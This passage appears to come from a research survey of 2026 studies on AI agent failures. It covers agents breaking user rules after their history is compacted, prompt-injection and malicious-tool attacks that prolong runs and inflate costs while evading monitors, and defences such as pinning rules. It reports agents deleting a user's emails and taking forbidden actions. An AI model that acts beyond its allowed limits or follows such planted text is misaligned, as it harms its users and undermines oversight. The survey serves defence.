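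Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect across more models and more kinds of rule. Each test session starts with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work follows, and the host compacts the history. The user then asks for something the rule forbids, and the agent has to respond with a tool call. A program checks whether the call would break the rule, for instance by emailing an address outside the company. The tools are simulated, so the calls have no real effect.

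Chen ran nine tasks on seven models under seven conditions, three times each, which makes 1,323 episodes. The measure of decay is

decay = v(compacted history + request) − v(full history + same request)

where v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule. The request is identical in both terms, so the only change is what compaction did to the history. If an agent breaks the rule in none of 27 episodes with the full history and in 16 of 27 after compaction, the decay is 59 percentage points.

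No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it most often, at 59% each, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 41%, Qwen3.6-27B at 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19% and Gemini-3.5-flash at 4%. GLM-5.1 stayed at zero. A larger run on five of the models found an average decay of 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

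The 30% is larger than it looks because the models took the forbidden action in only 47% of episodes when Chen gave them no rule. They would refuse some of the requests anyway. Compaction therefore undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action in 59% of episodes after compaction, against 37% when it had never received the rule. Chen attributes this to the summary presenting the forbidden task as pending work. That may be right, but the gap is only six episodes out of 27.

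Whether agents broke the rule depended heavily on whether the summary still contained it. A separate language model checked for the rule in 405 summarised histories from five models, including some from the attack conditions. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out.

That comparison alone could mislead, since models that write poor summaries might also be less obedient. Chen therefore edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it had an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. This rules out length as the cause in these tests, though 5,900 tokens is too short to show much about context rot.

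### Which rules disappear, and from where

Five of the nine tasks involved arbitrary company rules: no external email, English-only messages, a set channel for status reports, one approved server region and a $100 spending limit. Decay averaged 50 points on these tasks and was highest, at 67, for the English-only rule. The other four tasks involved safety norms that models learn in training. Decay on these averaged 6 points: 14 for deleting tables in a production database, 10 for reading a secret key, and zero for both disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs.

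A summary can lose either kind of rule. Without the written rule, a model will still often refuse to disclose a social security number, but it has not learned from training that this company sends status reports through a particular channel. A safety test built only from obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem. The shop owner's rule is closer to the reporting rule, because changing a database is a normal part of a coding agent's work.

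Where a rule was stored mattered as much as what it said. Chen delivered the same company rules to three models in four ways. Decay was zero when the rule was in the system message, which the host kept out of compaction. It was 50 points for a user's instruction, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory and 33 for a rule returned by a tool. After deleting Yue's emails, her agent apologised and, Windows Central reports, said it had saved to memory a hard rule that it must get approval first. If the host loads such an entry into the conversation as ordinary text, the next compaction can drop it too.

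Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules and 15 episodes for each pairing.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently came from its own summaries, since it broke the rules in more than half of episodes when it worked from another model's. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser and not the agent is too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Still, a developer who switches to a cheaper summariser can change how safely an agent behaves without changing the agent itself.

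### Short summaries and staged tasks

Chen, the study's only author, built all nine scenarios, each with one clear rule and one request that plainly conflicts with it. Most comparisons rest on 15 to 27 episodes per model. Chen also deliberately kept the summaries short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A host that allows a long summary should therefore see fewer violations than the headline figure after one compaction. But long sessions are compacted many times, and in another of Chen's tests violations reached 78% after four rounds.

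Chen repeated the test on memory components from widely used agent frameworks, with 20 episodes each. DeepSeek broke the rule in 65% of episodes with a summarising component in LangGraph and in 95% with LangMem's official summarising component. GLM broke it in 70% of episodes with the LangMem component. With an AutoGen component that simply drops the oldest messages, DeepSeek broke the rule in every episode. One method in the main tests, which keeps the oldest turn as well as the newest ones, had no violations, but it would offer less protection to a rule that a user states halfway through a session.

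The best evidence from more realistic work comes from Salle and colleagues, who had agents rebuild open-source command-line programs from the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The opening message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the rise may also come from a change in the mix of models, because the average for the thirtieth summary includes only runs that were summarised at least 30 times.

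GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on the rebuilding task barely changed with how often the host compacted the history, so an operator who watched only the scores would not have noticed the omissions.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. Most of those methods used small open models, and two didn't use a language model to write a summary. Retention was lowest in a set of histories that joined about 128 separate chats end to end, where an instruction from the first chat could reasonably look out of date by the last. Even the best method kept no more than 28.6% of instructions that had occurred naturally in coding tasks. The 81% from real sessions is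 probably a better guide to current coding agents, although it too comes from a small sample.

A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Some agents in the rebuilding task did cheat, but Salle and colleagues found that they had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused it. Cheating may even cause rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to copy it into a summary. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a test of 90 runs, all with a forbidden tool available. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them, but no agent tried to use the tool. Hints in the tool descriptions about what was allowed may have been enough to prevent it.

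### When outside content makes the loss likelier

An outsider who can get text into an agent's history, for example through a web page or a tool result, can influence what the summary leaves out. In Chen's main tests, two simple versions of this attack didn't raise the average violation rate, which was 26% and 28%, against 30% with ordinary compaction. But for the two models that had held up best, one version raised GLM's rate from 0% to 22%, and the other raised Gemini's from 4% to 19%.

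Attacks tuned to a particular model caused more violations. On the five company rules, a long outside document with no text aimed at the summariser led to violations in 40% of episodes for Claude and GLM and 85% for DeepSeek. With the most effective text for each model, the rates rose to 65% for Claude, 85% for GLM and 100% for DeepSeek. A low violation rate under one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a summariser is safe.

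This attack succeeds when a legitimate instruction disappears, whereas most indirect prompt injection depends on the agent following an instruction the attacker added. Compaction may discard the attacker's text at the same time, leaving an investigator with an ordinary-looking summary and an ordinary user request. Chen also tried marking outside content as untrusted data, a common defence against injection. Violations stayed at 43% without the attack and 45% with it, because labelling outside text doesn't restore a rule already missing from the summary.

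### Putting the rule back

Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation by how they phrase it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, introducing an instruction as an important constraint raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%. Stating it near the end of the history or repeating it also helped, but none of these methods made survival reliable.

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning, in which the host keeps a separate copy of each rule, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, violations fell to 0% in all seven models, both after ordinary compaction and under the two simple attacks.

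Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three of the models permitted versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the limit. They completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

The defence failed most often when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rule. Agents then broke the rule in 17% of episodes. Labelling the rule as something that conversation could not override reduced this to 10%. The model can't reliably tell the real operator from an impostor as long as both reach it as text, so Chen argues for a separate channel through which only the operator can change rules. Pinning also requires a rule that the host can quote, so it doesn't cover unwritten expectations.

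A similar idea worked less well in the inbox experiment. When Wang and colleagues restated the owner's instruction in the first message after compaction, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. The summary was the same with or without the restated instruction, and in at least one session it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, an error that restating the rule doesn't correct.

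SafeContext, the system Santos-Grueiro tested in May 2026, is similar to constraint pinning, but its results were much weaker. It reserves part of the input for rules, so that other material can't push them out, and adds short reminders near the final request when space runs low. Pinning with reminders raised the share of answers that respected every rule to about 6%, from about 3% when old text was cut off. It made almost no difference on that measure compared with a well-structured summary, though the average share of rules respected rose by about 6 percentage points.

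The two set-ups differ enough to explain most of the gap. Santos-Grueiro used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and limited the entire input to 260 tokens. Those models broke at least one rule in most answers even with the rules pinned. Chen's models always followed a rule that was in their context, so putting it back was enough. Pinning can restore compliance only to the level the model would have shown without compaction.

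Putting rules in the system message worked as well as pinning in Chen's tests, with no violations under ordinary compaction or attack. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories through the memory components of two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and found that rules in the system message survived at every level of crowding, while rules in the ordinary conversation had all disappeared by the time the history filled the available space. But the developer normally writes the system message before a session begins, so it usually won't include rules that arrive as part of a request, as Yue's and the shop owner's did. Pinning can give these rules similar protection.

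The host then needs a way to recognise when a user states a rule. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any standing instruction to a list, which the host attached to every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, agents chose the one that followed the instruction 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary. The small model reads only what the user writes, so it can't add text from a web page to the list, but it also misses any legitimate rule that arrives in a company document.

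A list of rules can grow too long for the space reserved for it. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 deliberately overloaded cases. A host that inserted as many of the applicable rules as would fit ran the model with an incomplete set in 25 of them. When the host first checked whether all the rules would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. Even a complete set of rules doesn't force the model to comply, so an action like deleting an inbox still needs an approval step that the host enforces.

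## How can an agent be kept calling tools after its work is done?

When the shop's agent produces its closing message, the host doesn't check that the old date library is gone. The decision to stop is a model output, so anything in the input can affect it, including text that strangers wrote.

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for an agent to finish. Some hosts ask the model whether the task is complete, some treat a reply without a tool call as the end, and others rely on an outside check, such as a test suite or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues believe that the vast majority of deployed systems use one of the first two methods, though they cite no survey. An outside check is harder to manipulate, but it needs a result that somebody can check, such as all tests passing. A task like "make the code cleaner" has no such result, because there is always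 something left to clean.

### Loops nobody intended

An agent can keep calling tools even without an attacker. If the shop's bug tracker is down, the search tool returns an error, and the agent is likely to try the same search again. If the owner asked for cleaner code, there is still more to improve after every round of edits. And if one agent writes changes while another reviews them, the two can keep passing the work back and forth because each reply prompts another.

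Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such loops in the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects. Their program traced paths where an agent could repeat model calls, tool calls or handovers to other agents, then checked whether any limit covered the whole path. It flagged 74 cases. Two of the researchers examined each case, and the team confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations among several agents with no cap on turns (14).

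Code in the LiteRAG project prompts the model for a plan and repeats the prompt until it can parse the answer. It discards the error each time, so a model that keeps producing badly formatted plans keeps getting the same prompt. In a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template, the code responds to an empty answer by adding a message that requests a real one and calling the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt makes the input longer, which may make a usable answer less likely.

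The common frameworks for building agents let developers limit the number of rounds, but developers can leave the limit out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong loop. Suppose the shop's coding agent may take ten rounds per attempt, and a reviewing agent starts a new attempt whenever it rejects the result. The coding agent can then run far more than ten rounds, because nothing limits the number of attempts.

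Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case. This isn't the rate at which agents get stuck, because Hou and colleagues read code rather than observing running agents. Most of these loops would presumably end once the model produced something usable. On the other hand, the search left out agents that repeat themselves without making progress when nothing in the code reveals it. An outsider may also be able to trigger a loop that a developer left in by accident, for example by submitting a document that always causes an error.

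### False signals about progress

Xu and colleagues studied attacks that make a finished task look unfinished. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection to plant text stating, for example, that the agent has covered only part of the topic, or that experts would consult more sources before answering. The text contains no instruction to steal or delete anything.

The researchers wrote ten kinds of misleading text and tested them on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. They ran every combination five times. They simulated the tools so that broken links and changed web pages couldn't affect the results. They measured the number of steps the agent took with the planted text, divided by the number it took without it.

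On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as usual. In the paper's results table, GPT-4o-mini was the most affected, at 3.50 times, and GLM-5 the least, at 1.31, although the accompanying text names two other models. Praise for the agent's progress lengthened runs the most, followed by false claims of authority. In some cases the planted text did not lengthen the run at all. Kimi-K2-Thinking took slightly fewer steps than usual when the text described a circular chain of prerequisites.

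Tasks with a clear end were harder to prolong. False claims of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics, where an agent can check its own answer. Vague completion criteria therefore help attackers as well as causing accidents.

The second part of the study tailored the planted text to each agent and task. LoopTrap, the attack program, first runs an agent eight times on trivial questions, such as the capital of France. Half of these runs include planted text, to find out which kind of pressure prolongs that agent's work the most. A language model then writes a text for the specific task and revises it after each failure. Tailoring the text raised the average to 3.57 times the usual number of steps, with a peak of 25 times.

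One task asked which two capitals in ASEAN, a group of South-East Asian countries, are furthest apart. GPT-4o normally needed six steps. The tailored text divided the question into phases and called for checks against several sources. The agent then searched six websites for a table of distances, taking 24 steps to reach the same answer it had reached in seven with a generic text.

LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of agent-task pairs. It had up to 20 rounds for each pair, with as many as three attempts per round, so 86.3% isn't the success rate to expect from a single planted web page. It also used the agent's record of reasoning and actions to revise its texts, so a real attacker would need a similar agent to practise on. A run of 3.57 times the usual number of steps is longer but still finite, although Xu and colleagues write of unbounded loops.

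### Tools that lead back to one another

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) put the misleading text in the tools themselves. They built 14 simple tools on three MCP servers. Some require the agent to repeat a word more often with every call. Others lead it through stages such as analysis, validation and refinement, then send it back to the first stage. The rest add side tasks the user never requested. The agent needs none of these tools to answer the user's question, but they look like ways to do more thorough work, and each tool's output includes an instruction about what to call next.

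The researchers added the 14 tools to Qwen-Code, a coding agent that already had 44 ordinary tools. Five models worked on seven programming problems, all of which they could solve in a standard installation. With the extra tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 5.5 times as many tokens and MiniMax-M2 used 142.4 times as many. MiniMax-M2's average token use rose from 45,900 to 6.5 million, and its running time rose from 82 seconds to about 38 minutes.

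Some runs used up their whole budget without finishing or producing anything. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times as many tokens as usual. With only seven problems, one run like that can account for much of a model's average.

In a second set-up, a simpler agent chose from 100 randomly drawn tools, with or without the 14 malicious ones. Adding the ordinary tools often didn't dilute the malicious tools' effect on token use. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GLM-4.7 used 7.6 times its normal number of tokens with the malicious tools alone and 14.6 times with both kinds, the largest increase in this set-up. Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the repetition less regular and so harder to recognise, but they didn't test this explanation.

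They also tried a method that suppresses words that tend to prolong a model's reasoning. The loops continued, because shortening each step doesn't reduce the number of steps.

These tools return plain instructions to call another tool and repeat the cycle, so a person who read them would have a good chance of noticing the attack. It depends on nobody reading them, which is plausible when a user installs a server from a public registry.

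### A tool that delays its result

The user doesn't need Lee and colleagues' tools, but *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters tools the agent does need. The attacker keeps a working MCP server's function names and true result but changes the text around them. The altered tool requires several calls, and the model has to write out a long stretch of filler in each one. If the model shortens the filler, the tool returns a request to correct it. After the last call, the tool returns the true result and the agent completes the user's task.

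A search program made small changes to the tool's text and kept the versions that produced long runs and correct answers. The researchers tested the result on six models with 464 requests that each needed only one tool, drawn from two collections. On one collection, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase for any model was a factor of 65.5.

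Monitoring rarely caught the attack. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch for suspicious behaviour in their own work, and gave the full record of each run to two models trained to detect unsafe content. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The detectors missed the attack because a long list of filler contains no harmful material, and the models doing the task treated the filler as a required part of the procedure. The tests used a simulated agent with fixed tool results, so the detection rates might differ in a working product.

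### A truthful tool and a reasonable request

A user who controls only the wording of a request can also lengthen a run, though not by much. Li and Wang (2026), in *Sponge Tool Attack*, had a language model reword requests to make the agent call tools more often without changing what the requests meant. Across six models, the average increase ranged from about 0.9 to 3.6 calls per task. Most of the changes in tool use came in the middle and late stages of a run, when the agent increasingly chose unsuitable tools.

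The attack in *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) combines a request with a tool. The attacker is a customer of a company that sells subscription business software and lets customers propose MCP tools for its agent. The company reviews each tool before adding it and pays for the agent's computing.

In the main example, the customer asks the agent to create a channel for a team, post a message in it and, before stopping, confirm that the company directory has finished synchronising. The customer also supplies a tool that reports whether any directory updates are outstanding. The tool returns one answer per call and contains no loop, and its output includes no false information or instructions to call it again.

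When the directory is up to date, the agent does the work, gets a report that synchronisation is complete, and stops after five calls in total. When updates keep arriving, the tool accurately reports that synchronisation is still in progress. The request allows the agent to stop only once synchronisation is complete, so it calls the tool again and gets another accurate report. In all three such runs, the agent made 200 calls and stopped only because it reached its 200-round limit.

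Yu and colleagues then varied the parts separately on Qwen3.8-27B, with a limit of 40 rounds. The table gives the median number of calls.

| What the agent was given | All calls | Calls to the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original request and status tool, updates keep arriving | 4 | 0 |
| Request to wait, but no status tool | 7 | 0 |
| Request to wait and status tool, no new updates | 5 | 1 |
| The same pair, ten updates arrive and then stop | 37 | 33 |
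| The same pair, updates keep arriving | 40 (the limit) | 36 |
| The same pair, updates keep arriving, but the tool checks only those known at its first call | 22 | 18 |

The long loop requires the request to wait, the status tool, and a directory that is out of date. The agent never calls the status tool without the request to wait, and it stops after a few extra calls if the tool is missing.

The last row suggests a way to avoid this. Updates still arrive, but the tool now reports whether the directory has caught up to a fixed point, such as noon. The agent finishes normally because this condition can be met while updates continue, whereas waiting until no changes are left may never end.

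Yu and colleagues simulated the directory, and in these tests it could never catch up because a new update arrived every three seconds and the synchroniser needed four seconds to apply each one. A real directory that worked this way would be faulty. But the agent also made 37 calls when the updates stopped after ten, so even a temporary backlog can cause many tool calls.

Whether the agent was malfunctioning is debatable, since the user had told it to wait. But a sensible employee would check a few times, report that the directory was still updating, and stop. Claude Sonnet 5 came closer to this on the same office task, with a tool and request chosen for that model. It stopped by itself after 26 calls.

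### Why separate reviews can miss the loop

Reviewing the status tool and the customer's request separately can miss the 200-call loop they produce together, even if each review is correct. A reviewer who reads the tool's code finds that it matches its description, and on a test system with no updates waiting, the tool reports completion on the first call. A second reviewer, who reads the request, finds a customer who wants a job finished properly. Screening documents one at a time misses a harmful request scattered across them in the same way.

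Yu and colleagues ran several detectors on 22 status tools from their project, without the matching requests. Four commercial or open-source scanners and a review by a language model flagged none of the tools. Two detectors from earlier research flagged one and three, respectively. A simple check for tools that keep returning changing "pending" results did best, flagging six.

The evidence about reviewing requests is less clear. No review results survive for the 200-call example. In the related 40-round tests, an automated reviewer scored each wording of the request three times on a scale from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.7. The first wording failed with a median of 0.6. A paraphrase passed with a median of exactly 0.7, although one of its scores was 0.4. The reviewer gave both wordings some failing scores, but an attacker who can try several wordings needs only one that passes.

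A better review would run the tool and the request together while the service is busy, but a company can't test every tool with every request its customers might make.

### Loops that still deliver the right result

Early work on agent loops mostly produced visible failures. In 2024, Boyang Zhang and colleagues described malfunction amplification, where an attacker's input pushes an agent into repetitive or irrelevant actions. Zhou and colleagues note that these loops often stopped the agent from completing its task. A user who gets no answer is likely to complain, and somebody then checks the record of what the agent did, but if the answer is correct, nobody may notice a problem until they see the bill.

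Zhou and colleagues designed their attack to keep the answer correct. They counted a run as successful only if the agent both followed the long procedure and completed the task. Between 76% and 96% of runs succeeded, depending on the model and the set of requests. With the unaltered tools, agents answered correctly in 84% to 100% of runs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the two rates were almost equal on one set of requests, at 96.2% and 98.1%, but for another model they differed by 19 points. The true loss of accuracy may be smaller, because a run that skipped the long procedure but gave the right answer counted as a failure.

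The effect of Lee and colleagues' circular tools depended on the task. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, most models stayed near their normal accuracy but used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, three of the six models fell below 10%. On competition mathematics, two lost 36.7 points. Lee and colleagues argue that programming and mathematics involve repeated checking, and each check is another point where the malicious tools can divert the agent. The agent then runs out of budget or spoils a solution that was already correct.

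Some of those models did badly even before the attack. In the runs that suppressed reasoning words, Kimi-K2-Thinking with ordinary tools solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems, which is very low for such simple tasks. The agent set-up may have made the models unusually fragile.

Li and Wang report that rewording the request changed accuracy by less than three points in tests with two models and four agent frameworks. When Yu and colleagues tried an adapted version of the attack, only 16 of 24 runs passed the task checks. In their version, the rewordings were chosen without requiring the task to succeed, which may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy because their simulated tools didn't have to return true information.

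Yu and colleagues report that every OverServe run in their main tests passed the original task checks. In the directory example, those checks tested whether the channel and an associated message existed, but did not cover the message's wording or whether the directory had finished synchronising. The 200-call runs failed to complete the customer's full request, but a company that checks only for the channel would record them as successes.

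### Why the amplification factors aren't comparable

Each study reports an amplification factor, the amount of some resource used under attack divided by a baseline, but the studies count different resources and use different baselines.

| Study | What it counts | Baseline | Largest headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Steps | The same task without planted text | 25 times |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output tokens | The same agent without the 14 tools | 142.4 times |
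| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | The unaltered tool | 658 times |
| Yu and colleagues | Mostly tool calls or API requests | The original task, or the same tool and request with nothing pending | 93.9 times |
| Li and Wang | Additional tool calls | The request before rewording | 3.6 extra calls |

For the same output under attack, the factor is larger when a model normally writes less. Mistral Large's output rose by a factor of 658, from 87 tokens to 57,255. On the same requests, Seed-32B wrote more under attack, 90,298 tokens, but its factor was only 95 because it normally wrote 950.

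The limit on a run matters just as much. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 output tokens per model response and about six tool calls, a ceiling of roughly 98,000 tokens. For every model, attacked runs averaged more than half that ceiling. In the directory example, the agent would have made more than 200 calls if the researchers had let it, so the factor of 40 mainly reflects the limit they set.

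The measured increase in an agent's work depends on the baseline and the resource counted. In the 40-round tests, the agent made 40 calls under attack, which is ten times the four it needed for the original request and eight times the five it made with the same tool and request when the directory was up to date. In a set of 12 OverServe runs, the median increase in total tokens was 8.7 times, but it was 1.6 times when Yu and colleagues estimated it without counting repeated input again at every step. How that difference affects the bill depends on how the provider charges for repeated input.

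The fairest comparison is by Yu and colleagues, who ran several attacks on the same two tasks and two models, with a limit of 40 rounds. With updates pending, OverServe multiplied tool calls by 7 to 10, a LoopTrap-style attack by 2.5 to 10, and the rewording attack by less than 2. The LoopTrap version used fixed strategies instead of the program that tailors them, so the result may understate the full attack's effect. In one pairing of task and model, it reached the 40-call limit, as OverServe did, but it also did so when the service had no updates pending, so an ordinary test before release would have exposed it.

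## What does a runaway agent session cost, and who pays?

A large amplification factor can still produce a small bill. The altered tool that multiplied Mistral Large's output by 658 made the model generate only about 57,000 tokens, which would cost 86 cents at an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens. The cost becomes serious when a session runs much longer or when sessions like this happen thousands of times.

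### From serverless functions to agents

The name "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, where a developer uploads small functions and a cloud company runs them whenever a request arrives. The developer pays only for the time the functions run, rather than renting a fixed machine.

If an attacker floods an ordinary server with requests, the server becomes slow or unreachable. A serverless platform responds by running more copies of the function, so the service stays up and its owner gets a larger bill. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the deliberate, mass and continual triggering of functions until the victim runs out of money. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites an earlier form of the idea, in a 2008 article by Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing.

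The attack can be slow. Kelly and colleagues describe a "leech", a program that triggers functions slowly enough to stay under the platform's rate limits and look like ordinary traffic. In their example, a company uses one against a start-up that threatens its business. The start-up pays for the false usage, borrows money based on its apparent growth, and is left with the debt when the traffic stops.

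A strict limit on requests would cap the bill, but an attacker could then use up the allowance and shut out real customers, turning a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Limits on agents involve the same trade-off.

An attacker targeting a serverless application needs a great many requests, because each one triggers a short piece of work. With an agent, one request can lead to dozens of model calls, each more expensive than the last. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to agents and attributes the rising cost to the tool returns that the host keeps in the history.

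### Why one tool return costs more than once

Each model call includes the whole session record so far, and the provider charges for all of it every time. If a tool returns 1,000 tokens after the first call, those tokens are part of the input to every later call. In a session of 50 calls, the provider charges for them 49 times.

Let P be the size of the starting prompt in tokens, T the size of each tool return, and N the number of calls. The first input contains P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. Adding them up gives

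total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, a session of 5 calls uses 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 input tokens, and a session of 50 calls uses 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the short session costs $0.06 and the long one costs $3.98, about 66 times as much for ten times as many calls.

By the time the shop's agent sends its twentieth input, of 43,000 tokens, the owner has paid for 480,000.

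The formula leaves out the model's output, which usually costs more per token than input and stays in the history. It also assumes that the host never shortens that history. Once a host begins compacting the history at a fixed size, no single input can grow much beyond that size, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

Zhang and colleagues checked the repeated charge in eight sessions in which a GPT-5.5 agent had to retrieve a three-page document. When they added 400 tokens of padding to the first return only, each of the three later calls contained between 404 and 407 extra tokens. When they padded every return, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent found the right information in all eight sessions, but the researchers excluded the token counts from two of them because of unexplained jumps.

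### What discounts for repeated input change

Providers can store the results of processing the start of an input and reuse them when the next input begins with the same text. They charge less for these cached tokens. Caching suits agents well because each input repeats the previous one and adds to the end.

If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill for the 50-call session falls from $3.98 to $0.54. Only 51,000 of its input tokens are new, from the starting prompt and the 49 returns that arrive before the last call. The other 1,274,000 are repeats, which still account for most of the bill. The five-call session falls from $0.06 to about $0.02, so the long session now costs 24 times as much as the short one.

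The discount lowers the bill but doesn't change how it grows, because doubling the length of a long session still nearly quadruples the number of repeated tokens. The discount is also lost if the cache expires after a period without use. If the host changes something early in the record, everything after the change counts as new. Compaction makes this kind of change, so it reduces the number of tokens but loses some of the discount on those that remain.

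### A factor of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

In Zhang and colleagues' main scenario, the attacker has no access to the victim's computer or model account but controls the results of a remote service that the agent already uses. The results contain extra text and give the agent a reason to request more. The researchers built six versions of the attack, including one that returned padding of similar size every time and another that began with small, ordinary-looking results and enlarged them once the session was under way.

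The 243 recorded runs, including harmless ones for comparison, covered six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen3 235B. The amplification factor is a session's total input divided by the input to its first call. The highest was 14,293, on Mistral Large.

The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025. The averages were $0.82 and $0.014. These figures cover only the 69 attacked and nine harmless sessions with a listed price, and they exclude cache discounts. The comparison is also rough because the harmless sessions had a different task.

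The factor sounds much more alarming than the bill, partly because it divides the total by the first input, which can be very short. In the 50-call example, the total of 1,325,000 tokens is 663 times the 2,000-token starting prompt. With a 100-token prompt, the total would fall to 1,230,000 and the bill from $3.98 to $3.69, but the factor would rise to 12,300.

The baseline also inflates the number. Zhang and colleagues divide by one call rather than an ordinary session, so any session with several calls has a factor well above 1. Harmless sessions on GPT-4o had a median factor of 36, and one reached 209. The constant-padding attack on the same model had a median of 5,778, about 160 times the harmless median.

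Much of the extra cost depends on how long the agent keeps going. A separate test fixed every session at four rounds and counted cache discounts. In that test, the constant-padding attack cost 25% more than a harmless session with one provider and 31% more with another. The version that starts small cost the same as a harmless session or slightly less. It needs a longer session to do damage, but it is better at prolonging sessions with some models. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs with constant padding ended within two rounds, at an average factor of 23, while runs that started small averaged 386.

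A few dollars per session can still add up, because an attacker who controls one popular service can affect every agent that uses it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day that call such a service. At the study's average costs, the daily bill would rise from $140 to $8,200. This is an upper-end estimate because it assumes that every session calls the service and no limit stops any of them. But the six model families are now old, and an agent on a more expensive model with a larger context window could spend more before it stopped.

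### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

If old tool returns cause the cost, a host could delete them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two providers, Groq and Mistral, on 12 short tasks, such as adding up numbers or taking a majority vote, where the agent received the data over three tool calls. The host either kept earlier returns in full, replaced them with a note that something had been removed, or replaced them with a short list of facts. An ordinary program wrote the list, so compressing the returns needed no extra model call.

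In one version of the tasks, each return repeated the facts collected so far, so the agent didn't need the earlier returns. Keeping everything cost 35.9% more than deleting and 30.0% more than compressing on Mistral, and 22.3% and 21.2% more on Groq. On Mistral, keeping everything used 46% more input than deleting, a larger increase than the one in cost. Cache discounts may explain part of the gap, and the cost also included output.

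In the other version, each return held a fact that appeared nowhere else. The agent solved only 2 of the 12 tasks on each provider with deletion, but 10 on one and 11 on the other with compression, about as many as with the full history.

These savings are tiny in absolute terms, with a median of about a hundredth of a cent per session, because the sessions were short. Based on the formula, they should grow in longer sessions. The harder problem is deciding what to keep. A program can pick a number out of a record with a known format, but a web page or an email thread would probably need a model to summarise it. The summary also costs money and can leave out the owner's rules.

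### The same kind of attack on a deployed assistant

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested a cost attack on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. OpenClaw users can add "skills", packages of instructions and code, and a public registry offers more than 5,700 of them. The researchers wrote a skill that fetches news headlines but first makes the agent complete an unnecessary verification procedure. They ran it on their own installation, with real billing.

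The paper's abstract reports token use of 6 to 7 times the normal level on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 9 times in an expensive failed run. The results section of the revised version covers three models and reports a wider range of token use as the procedure gets longer.

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, longest procedure | Increase | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
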